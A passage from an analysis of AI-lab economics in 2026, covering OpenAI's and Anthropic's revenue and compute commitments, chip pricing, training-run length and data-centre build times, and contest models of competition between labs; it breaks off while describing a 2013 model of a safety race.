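OpenAI's revenue has grown almost as fast. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of the same quarter of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently. The operating loss also kept growing, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*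 (2026), a Chinese account of the same investor documents, adds that the third-quarter loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. With that included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 per dollar of revenue, somewhat less than in 2025. Operating losses differ from cash spent, so these figures don't show how quickly OpenAI is using up its money.

OpenAI would have had to cut its costs, excluding stock-based pay, by a little more than half to cover them with its third-quarter revenue. If its largest training run shrank in the same proportion, and the price of compute kept falling by a third each year, the run would return to its old size in under two years, even with no growth in revenue. Losing outside funding would therefore sharply reduce OpenAI's training, but only temporarily unless revenue also fell.

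### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports on the original S-1 gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, partly because the company had left its own total blank. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for chips that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave a total of as much as $750 billion, including chip leases, and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

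The amended filing replaced these with $895.4 billion, covering purchase commitments and leases signed before and after 30 September 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A further amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The rest is due from 2031 to 2045. The stated total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

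Most of the payments are hard to avoid. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less firmly committed, because either someone has a right to end the contract or the supplier must first obtain financing, buildings or permits.

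Anthropic's customers have made few commitments to keep buying, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company's costs are therefore much more certain than its income. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it can still pay its costs if demand is lower than expected.

That caution costs money when demand is strong. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at prices it called significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. A premium of about 50% would be enough to explain the whole rise in compute costs from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The rise may therefore come mostly from buying late in a tight market, which would make it less alarming than it looks from the growth rates.

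### The share sell-off and doubts about financing

In late October 2026 investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13% on 29 October, their worst day on record, after growth in search advertising slowed. Amazon then reported a sharp fall in free cash flow, the money left after investment. Both companies use this money to build the data centres that labs rent.

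A larger fall came on 5 November, when the main US index of chip shares lost as much as 11.2% and Nvidia lost 9%. Two days earlier, voters in the midterm elections had "overwhelmingly rejected data centers", according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) lists worries about financing, construction delays and returns on AI spending. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028.

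The strongest warning sign was the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default, which reached a record. CoreWeave is one of the "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. Elon Musk had written in October that debt markets were almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. Musk is not a neutral source, because his company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds for customers, including Anthropic, but the rise in CoreWeave's insurance cost is consistent with his claim.

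Even a lab with plenty of cash depends on data-centre companies being able to borrow. Labs rent most of their compute, and the supplier usually has to pay for the buildings and chips before it receives any rent. If the supplier can't borrow, the lab may not get the chips it has ordered. Anthropic warns investors that suppliers in this position might deliver late, deliver less or charge more.

The strongest evidence against a general loss of funding came two weeks after the November fall, when investors who were selling chip shares were still willing to fund Anthropic, whose revenue exceeded its compute bill. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and sold far more of them than planned. This offering and a private sale raised about $117.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), enough to cover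 more than a year and a half of payments at the rate due over the next twelve months. The shares opened 34% above the offering price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised earlier. OpenAI is losing money, and its financial position is less clear. It has postponed its stock market listing until 2027 and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with an initial $11 billion in hand by November.

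The private sale brought in $26 billion from Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft, which all sell chips, parts, manufacturing or computing and so have a direct interest in Anthropic's spending. When a shortage raises their profits, they can invest some of those profits in the labs, which keeps demand high. In a slump, falling chip profits would leave them less to invest. Google and Amazon have also offered Anthropic up to $35 billion of further financing, but it depends on revenue targets and the delivery of capacity, so it would be hardest to draw on when Anthropic most needed it.

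### How long contracts would keep compute flowing

A loss of confidence among investors would take time to affect training runs, because the labs and their suppliers have already signed contracts. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion over those 17 quarters. It could add about $264 billion from the share sales, its cash and investments at the end of September, and an available credit line. After paying about $96 billion in costs other than compute, it would have $456 billion left, just enough to pay the $451.6 billion due by then.

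This rough calculation leaves out interest, fees and the estimated payments outside the total. It also assumes that revenue stays level, though it might fall in a slump. But it suggests that Anthropic could keep taking delivery of compute for years after its growth ended, as long as its suppliers could deliver.

The contracts also make it harder to save money when compute gets cheaper. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion through July 2033. If Google's prices fell by a third and the contract passed that on, Anthropic would still owe the same amount but would receive about 50% more compute. A minimum payment therefore works like a price elasticity of one, because the lab can't spend less when the price falls.

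Weak customer demand could even lead to larger training runs for a while. If a lab must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, and has no customers to serve with them, it gives up little by using them for training. But it could also rent them out, as SpaceX already does with part of its capacity, so the spare chips would go into training only if rental prices were low or the contract prevented subletting.

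Anthropic could lose some of its supply sooner, because from early 2027 either it or SpaceX can end their agreements on 90 days' notice. Those agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At that rate, one quarter would cost almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter. The replacement capacity is less certain, because nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable contracts falls due after September 2027. If a supplier lost its funding in 2027, the effect on Anthropic would therefore appear mainly in 2028 and later.

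### Why better chips may not mean cheaper computing

The price of compute has been falling by a third a year. The price labs pay may stop falling even if chips keep improving, because it also depends on how many chips factories can make and on demand for them.

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, and a new one does twice as much work but costs no more to make. If factories can't meet demand, a lab that is turning away customers will pay nearly $4 an hour for the new chip. The lab then pays about the same per FLOP as before, and the seller keeps the gain as profit.

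Sellers have to lower the price of a FLOP when supply grows faster than demand. With the price elasticity described earlier, the size of the change is:

**new price ÷ old price = (growth in demand at a constant price ÷ growth in supply)^(1 ÷ elasticity)**

Supply here means total FLOP, so it grows when factories make more chips and when chips get faster. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

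| Yearly growth in demand at a constant price | Change in price, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | down 41% | down 23% | down 12% |
| 2.6-fold | none | none | none |
| 3-fold | up 33% | up 15% | up 7% |
| 4-fold | up 137% | up 54% | up 24% |

If demand tripled, computing would become more expensive despite a large improvement in chips. Training runs could still grow, because the extra 1.6 units of capacity would exist at any price, and the labs with the most money would get much of it. In a shortage, better chips give buyers more computing rather than lower prices, and the size of the largest run depends on how much of the supply a lab can secure.

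The evidence from 2026 fits a shortage. Anthropic paid extra to get compute at short notice, and Alibaba raised its prices for AI computing. Memory has been especially scarce. Lang and Uberti write that the AI boom sent memory prices "skyrocketing". Those prices worsened a slowdown in personal computer sales, and Intel's shares fell 29% in a day after it forecast that the slowdown would be long.

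Scarce memory raises the cost of AI chips, which need a lot of it, but the labs are also outbidding other buyers, such as computer makers, which leaves more memory for data centres. AI capacity can therefore grow faster than the supply of memory until AI uses most of that supply. Expensive memory probably affects reinforcement learning and customer use more than pre-training, which depends less on memory.

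Profit margins help explain how chips can improve without labs paying less. Google gets far more performance per dollar from its own TPUs than the average chip buyer gets, probably partly because other buyers' prices include a chip company's profit. A large margin also gives sellers room to cut prices later if demand weakens or competitors take their customers.

Cheaper chips may not lower the rent that AI labs pay for computing. Nvidia passed on some of the gain from its Blackwell chips to buyers, who got more performance per dollar. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A cloud company that gets chips for less than buyers would be willing to pay can still charge its tenants the full market rent and keep the difference. Epoch AI's index of chip prices may therefore have fallen faster than the price that labs pay.

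Labs are trying to recover some of these profits. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and uses its own software to divide work among them, so no single chipmaker can raise prices without risking the loss of some of Anthropic's business. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it also leases chips and pays partners to house and run them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Leasing directly could remove part of the cloud companies' margin, but it can't create more memory or factory capacity. If every kind of chip needs the same scarce parts, the profit may move to the companies that make those parts.

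Labs are unlikely to face a loss of funding and a shortage of chips together for long, because their own spending causes much of the shortage. If investors withdrew, labs would order less, chip rental prices would fall, and chips bought by neoclouds that went bankrupt would still be available to new owners. Cheaper compute would then offset part of the lost funding.

Political resistance to data centres can reduce both supply and investors' confidence, but the UBS estimate implies that it would slow growth rather than stop it. If world capacity would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in a year, it would still grow about 2.1-fold if 30% of the additions were lost worldwide, not only in the United States.

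## How long a run can last and how long its data centre takes to build

A lab that can pay for a larger run can get the extra FLOP from more chips, faster chips or more time. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in the largest runs has grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about a third of the growth. Run length will probably stop growing first, because chips and methods improve so fast that a very long run is out of date before it ends.

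### Why a later start can win

Suppose a lab has a fixed sum to spend on chips and must finish training by a fixed date. An early start gives it more time, while a late start gives it better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated the best compromise. A lab that starts L years before the deadline gets effective compute in proportion to:

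**L × e^(−gL)**

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement in whatever improves while the lab waits. The first factor is the training time, and the second is the penalty for starting L years early with worse chips and methods. The derivative is (1 − gL) × e^(−gL), which is zero at L = 1/g. An extra month of training is worth more than the progress the lab gives up by starting a month sooner until the run reaches that length, after which it is worth less.

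| What improves while the lab waits | g | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1.37-fold a year | 0.31 | 3.2 years |
| Chips, 1.49-fold a year | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| Chips 1.37-fold, methods threefold | 1.41 | 8.5 months |
| The same, and the budget doubles every year | 2.11 | 5.7 months |

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that a training run should last at most 1.2 years, given progress in both chips and methods. They assumed that methods improve about 1.7-fold a year, an older estimate based on image-recognition models.

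When computing prices fall faster, the best run is therefore shorter, but it doesn't stay smaller for long. If methods improve threefold a year, speeding up progress in chips from 1.37-fold to 1.49-fold a year cuts the best length from 8.5 months to 8.0. The lab loses about 6% of its training time once, and the faster progress in chips makes up for it in about eight months.

A training run that misses the best length by a few months loses fairly little effective compute. When the best length is 8.5 months, a three-month run still gets 67% of the effective compute that the same budget could have bought, and a two-year run gets 45%. A lab can therefore shorten a run to release its model earlier and still keep most of the effective compute.

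Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) suggests how much a lab can gain by starting a run later. Magic, a small company that builds coding agents, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro on unseen text with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. A lab a year into a run with DeepSeek's recipe could have started over with Magic's and caught up in about a week on the same chips. The leading American labs probably have better recipes than DeepSeek's, so they would gain less.

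### When longer runs make sense

The last row of the table assumes that a lab has to wait for next year's money before it starts a run. In practice, it can start now and add chips as the money comes in. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their analysis, still assuming that the lab can't change its methods during the run. With the growth rates in that row, their equation gives a best run length of 7.1 months instead of 5.7.

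The rule also assumes that the lab buys its chips. A lab that rented by the hour would do best to wait almost until the deadline and then rent an enormous number of chips for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their rule fails for renters whose runs need only a small part of the available capacity. Frontier labs do rent, but nobody has enough idle chips for them to train this way. Under their long contracts they pay for the chips whether or not a run has started, so they wait mainly to gain better methods. If methods alone improve, at threefold a year, the best run length is 11 months.

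A bigger gap in the argument is that a lab doesn't always have to start again to use a new method. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The longest training run* objected that companies could move a partly trained model to new chips, and that a race to build advanced AI would give them strong reasons to reuse earlier models. OpenAI reused GPT-4o in this way. Labs can usually apply new kinds of post-training to an old model, but a new architecture usually needs a fresh pre-training run. The limit probably applies best to pre-training, and a model's total training, spread over several releases, can last much longer.

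### How long runs have lasted

Labs don't seem to choose the length of their runs by this rule. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 project by students working with Epoch AI, collected 95 runs of known length. The longest took six months. The chips were on average 2.5 years old when training began, which roughly halved the computing per dollar, so most labs weren't waiting for the newest hardware. Longer runs also got more FLOP per dollar, which suggests many labs could have gained by training for longer. New chips arrive only every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no better hardware.

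The students still found the longer limits plausible as upper bounds. Someone at Epoch AI later commented on the post that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. This makes runs shorter than the rule recommends.

Runs have nevertheless been getting longer. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) compared this trend with an updated version of the limit. In Epoch AI's sample of 38 language models, each among the five largest when it came out, training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 1.3 to 1.5). The limit from progress in chips and methods together was 8.6 months. Its interval was wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because progress in methods could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. The trend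 would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. An alternative version of the analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, set the limit at one year, which the trend would reach in March 2029.

The few runs since then with usable figures don't show whether run lengths are still rising. Extending the trend backwards gives about four months for early 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out, and Epoch AI's estimate for that model was 90 to 165 days. Grok 4's estimated 246 million chip-hours would have taken 51 days if all 200,000 of xAI's chips worked on it throughout, and longer if some did not. For GPT-6 Astra, a run length of three to six months is only an assumption. Chip-hours alone can't show how long a run took, so *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, looks for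 calendar time as well.

If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4). To keep the fivefold rate, labs would need to add chips faster.

### How long a data centre takes to build

If a training run's length is fixed, a run on a single site can grow only as fast as the site's computing capacity, unless the lab uses a larger share of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Given possible errors in the data, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

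OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, shows how closely runs can follow construction. Epoch AI estimates that the site held the equivalent of 250,000 H100 chips from December 2025 to March 2026, about as much computing power as OpenAI used for Astra. If Astra trained there in those months, it used all the computing power the site then had. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene's power at 824 megawatts in November, about four times the previous December's level. A run of the same length there could now be about four times larger.

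Growth at this pace gets harder as sites get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long a lab must wait for computing at different scales:

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
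| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrades to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

According to the article, these figures imply that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though it could add as little as four months.

The large sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had no working capacity in February 2025 and the equivalent of about 560,000 H100s by April 2026. Meta's Hyperion had none in December 2024, and its first phase should open in January 2028.

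Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most US markets, but an average wait of four years for power. The fastest projects are therefore probably a poor guide to how quickly labs could build if they all did so at once.

Current plans suggest that the power of the largest data centre will grow more slowly over the next year and a half. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. In Epoch's list of planned sites, the largest site's power rises from 946 megawatts in June 2026 to 2,263 in May 2028, or about 1.6-fold a year. Owners could expand some of these sites, but delays are more likely than early openings.

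### Why investors build in steps

A long construction time doesn't by itself slow growth. If a lab starts a data centre every year and makes each one three times larger than the last, the size of its newest site triples every year, whether construction takes one year or five. Growth slows if investors want to see what one site earns before they pay for the next.

Epoch AI's article on lead times argues that they will, because nobody knows how much a vastly larger investment would earn. A thousandfold increase all at once would be ruinous if it failed, so investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide again. Under that assumption, growth is:

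**yearly growth in investment = step size ^ (1 ÷ (years to build + years to judge the result))**

If each investment is ten times the last and judging each result takes half a year, investment grows 2.5-fold a year when building takes two years, 1.9-fold when it takes three and 1.5-fold when it takes five. The article estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030 on the existing trend. Longer waits would delay this until about 2035, reducing average growth from about 2.3-fold a year to about 1.5-fold.

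So far, investors have not waited. OpenAI's computing capacity grew more than fourfold in 2025, and Anthropic has signed contracts for capacity that it will receive years from now. Sales of existing models also give labs some information about returns long before a site is finished. There are signs that growth is slowing across the industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023, although 2023 was unusual because the industry was responding to ChatGPT.

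The argument may apply better to the labs' suppliers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that factories for turbines, transformers and copper wire pay off only over decades, so their owners need to believe that demand from AI will last 10 to 30 years. A lab confident about next year's revenue can still be unable to get a transformer because the manufacturer doubts that demand will last long enough to justify another factory.

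### How labs could keep runs growing

Labs can give their largest run a bigger share of the chips they already have. Epoch AI expected this to keep runs growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in total compute slowed. OpenAI could increase its share substantially, since Astra used only about 10% of the company's capacity. If that capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, returning to the 30% share that GPT-4.5 used would keep OpenAI's runs growing fivefold a year for about 19 months.

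A lab could also spread one run over several sites. Epoch AI describes training across networked campuses as uncommon, though developers have shown that it works at smaller scales. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, while the largest single site in the world held about 470,000.

If construction stalled and the largest data centre never drew more power, its owner could still train larger models by replacing old chips with new ones. Since 2024 the largest site's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year and its power 2.3-fold, so its computing per megawatt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. With power fixed, a run of fixed length could keep growing at about that pace. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware, so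 refitting a building saves at most about a third of the price of a new one.

Even pessimistic forecasts of construction and funding predict that growth will slow, not stop. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute will take until around 2050.

Slower progress in chips and methods would also let runs last longer. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* warns that without bigger sites, companies will have to stretch their runs over several years. At the present rate of progress, a competitor that started later would beat such a run. But if chips improved only 1.2-fold a year and methods 1.5-fold, the best run length would rise from 8.5 months to about 20, and a lab could get 2.4 times as many FLOP from the same chips by training for longer. A lab could make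 this gain only once, but it would offset more than a year of lost growth in the size of the largest sites if they had been growing 2.3-fold a year.

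## Competition between labs

The profit calculations so far have mostly assumed that a lab has no rivals. Such a lab enlarges its training run only if customers will pay more for the better model. A lab with rivals has another reason to enlarge its run, because it can lose customers when a rival's model improves.

### A simple contest

Economists analyse this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which competitors spend money to win a prize and can't recover it if they lose. Suppose n labs compete for a prize worth V dollars. Each buys an amount of compute, x, at a price of p per FLOP, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the compute. If the other labs together buy Y, a lab's expected profit is:

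**profit = V × x ÷ (x + Y) − p × x**

One more FLOP raises the lab's expected winnings by V × Y ÷ (x + Y)², and the lab keeps buying until this equals the price. If the labs are alike, they all buy the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x and the condition becomes V(n − 1) ÷ (n²x) = p. Multiplying both sides by x gives what each lab spends:

**p × x = (n − 1)V ÷ n²**

The price of compute isn't in this formula, so it doesn't affect how much each lab spends. With five labs and a $1 trillion prize, each spends $160 billion. If the price falls by a third, each lab gets about 1.5 times as much compute for the same money, so the price elasticity is exactly one. Each lab's chance of winning stays at 20%, but if one lab kept its compute at the old level while the others expanded, its chance would fall to 14%.

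A lab with no rivals in this contest would spend almost nothing, because it would win the prize with a single chip. Competition can therefore lead labs to keep increasing the size of their training runs when a lab without rivals would stop.

Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a more general version, in which a lab's chances depend on its compute raised to a power ε. Each lab then spends ε(n − 1)V ÷ n², which still doesn't depend on the price of computing. At ε = 0.3, a lab that doubles its compute improves its odds against any one rival by only 23%, and each of the five labs spends $48 billion.

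In a pure race, better methods don't change the size of the run either if every lab adopts them, because everyone's compute becomes more effective and each lab's share stays the same. The run keeps growing 1.49-fold a year as chips get cheaper. For a lone lab selling to a nearly satisfied market, however, fast progress in methods could shrink the most profitable run, because it leaves less for a larger run to add.

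The contest closely resembles a patent race, in which several firms seek the same invention and only the first gets the patent. If every dollar of research is equally likely to produce the discovery in a given week, a firm's chance of being first equals its share of total research spending. But a patent usually protects the winner for up to 20 years, while the most popular model on OpenRouter has usually kept its place for only a few months. If a lead lasts four months instead of a year, labs compete for a third of the year's profit with each run. They should then spend a third as much on each run but train three times as often.

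The contest model also assumes that labs can buy as much compute as they want at price p. If they are already buying every chip that factories can make, a larger prize only makes them bid up the price.

### When the prize grows

Since cheaper compute doesn't raise spending in this contest, it can't explain why spending on the largest runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. With the same number of labs, the prize, or at least the labs' estimate of it, would have to grow just as fast.

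The prize can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. Suppose each of five labs spends $25 billion a year on R&D compute, about half of what OpenAI committed to all its compute for 2026. By the formula, a prize of about $156 billion would justify that spending. After five years of 3.5-fold growth, the prize would be $82 trillion, which is most of the world's yearly output. Once the prize stopped growing, runs would grow only as fast as compute got cheaper.

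Spending can also respond to the price of compute if better AI makes the prize larger. Corchón models this by letting the prize grow with total effort. If the prize grows as total compute to the power κ, like the revenue in the section on diminishing returns, then n labs together spend a fraction (n − 1 + κ) ÷ n of it.

| How the prize depends on total compute | Share of the prize that a lone lab spends | Share that five labs spend together | Change in spending when compute gets a third cheaper |
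|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | almost none | 80% | none |
| κ = 0.18 | 18% | 84% | up 9% |
| κ = 0.45 | 45% | 89% | up 39% |

In the last two rows, the percentage in the final column is the same for one lab as for five. Competition makes the labs spend much more, but it doesn't make them respond more strongly to a fall in price. It changes the response only in the first row, where a lone lab would have no reason to enlarge its run.

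The first row describes a fairly unusual market, though. If customers no longer care how good a model is, they usually don't care which one is best either, so the reward for having the best one disappears. Labs don't race to build better readers of handwritten digits, for example. The race can outlast the demand for better models only where customers compete with each other, as traders do, or attackers and defenders of computer networks. A slightly better model is valuable to them however good both sides' models already are.

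### How labs describe the race

Executives have described their spending in similar terms. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting, partly because Google could use any spare capacity for other things. Mark Zuckerberg said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk for Meta.

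Both men were defending their companies' whole data-centre budgets, not larger training runs specifically. Both also run very profitable businesses that a rival's AI might damage, so part of what they would gain by winning is avoiding that loss.

Anthropic has no older business to protect, but it describes similar pressure in its share prospectus. Forlini quotes the company as needing "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" in an intensely competitive market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply that compute while developing their own AI, and Anthropic warns that they could serve their own needs first. Anthropic therefore has a reason to order early, since rivals may take any capacity it leaves. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company also expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve AI. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly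 to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weaker evidence than what Anthropic has bought.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

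These people help decide how their companies use compute, so their account of the pressure deserves some weight. It is also convenient for them, because it explains why they continue doing something they consider risky. The letter is about the speed of AI research in general, and a lab under pressure to move fast might run more experiments without enlarging its largest training run.

Anthropic's policy is consistent with the letter. The company supports a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly. But he committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other steps depend on agreement among companies and then among governments.

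### Whether the winner takes all

How hard labs race depends on what they expect the winner to get. The most extreme expectations come from "closing the loop", which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as a future stage in which agents could be capable enough to build and train models. If each model helped to build a better one, a small lead might widen until nobody could catch up, and the winner would get most of the future market for AI.

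Amodei thinks this process has begun and is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. However, he describes it as happening across the industry. If every lab speeds up together, none necessarily gets a lasting lead.

Leads have been short so far. Parekh notes that after Anthropic's coding tools succeeded, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google quickly followed with their own. He expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's published profit margins to decide how far to undercut it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June but warned that the lead could be fleeting, especially as Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Google's plan suggests that a lead is hard to keep, but also that a company that falls behind may respond by spending more.

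Followers can also catch up cheaply by using published methods or by training on the outputs of a leader's model, which is called distillation. An opinion article in The Daily Wire argues that most businesses don't need the best model, so a Chinese model with 80% of the capability at 20% of the cost would win far more of the market than a slightly better one at a premium price. Those percentages are illustrative, and programmers have mostly kept buying models close to the frontier. The argument is stronger for translation or customer service, where more customers are already satisfied.

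The effect of competition on training runs is harder to judge when customers can switch labs easily. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, according to Kahn. The company has been offering them discounts to sign contracts with a fixed minimum spend, but in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned that quarter. When switching is easy, a better model wins a lot of business, as it does on OpenRouter, but those customers will leave as soon as another lab does better. Labs then compete fiercely for gains that don't last, which favours frequent runs of moderate size over one enormous run.

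Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, argues that AI could become a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price. She notes that Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of its revenue. If models became hard to tell apart, labs might compete more through salespeople and discounts and less through training compute.

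Amodei's fear of overbuying compute is the clearest sign that at least one leading lab limits what it will spend to compete. In the example with a $1 trillion prize, four of the five labs would each spend $160 billion and win nothing. A lab that couldn't survive such a loss should spend less than the formula implies. Google and Meta could survive a much larger mistake than Anthropic. But caution has drawbacks too, as Anthropic found when it had to buy compute at short notice.

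### What would weaken the race

If one lab had a clear lead, both it and its rival would spend less. Suppose only two labs compete for the $1 trillion prize. If they are equally efficient, each spends $250 billion. If one gets three times as much useful compute per dollar, each spends about $188 billion, and if it gets ten times as much, each spends $83 billion. The weaker lab spends less because it has little hope of winning, so the leader can spend less and still stay ahead. Even the fall from $250 billion to $83 billion would offset only about three years of cheaper chips.

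If some labs dropped out, the largest training run would probably grow, because each remaining lab would spend more. Under Corchón's condition for taking part, a lab facing four equally efficient rivals should give up once its compute costs a third more than theirs. If five labs became two, total spending would fall from $800 billion to $500 billion, but each survivor's budget would rise from $160 billion to $250 billion. The pressure to outspend rivals would disappear only if a single lab were left.

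Lasting parity between labs would do more to shrink runs, if it reduced the reward for leading. If customers saw several models as equally good, labs would have to cut prices, and a lab that pulled slightly ahead might expect rivals to catch up before it had earned back the cost. Spending falls in proportion to the reward, so the reward would have to shrink by a third every year to offset cheaper computing and keep runs the same size. That might well happen for a few years as AI became a commodity. But a lab that believed it was close to automating AI research would still expect a large reward, whatever its present profits.

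Coordination could save the labs a lot of money. The table shows what one of five labs can expect when competing for a $1 trillion prize.

| What the labs do | Its chance of winning | Its expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| All five spend $160 billion | 20% | $40 billion |
| It alone cuts its spending to $80 billion | 11% | $31 billion |
| All five cut their spending to $80 billion | 20% | $120 billion |
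| The other four spend $80 billion and it spends $246 billion | 43% | $189 billion |

If all the labs halve their spending, each has the same chance of winning as before and three times the expected profit. But each can do better still by breaking the agreement, so the labs need a way to check on one another. The second row is consistent with someone signing *Pacing the Frontier* and continuing to train larger models. Cutting back alone costs the lab only $9 billion of expected profit, but it nearly halves its chance of winning, and many people at the labs care about who wins for reasons other than money. Amodei also notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

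*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and the chance that this AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster equals that team's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which runs from 0, if a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

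If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses:

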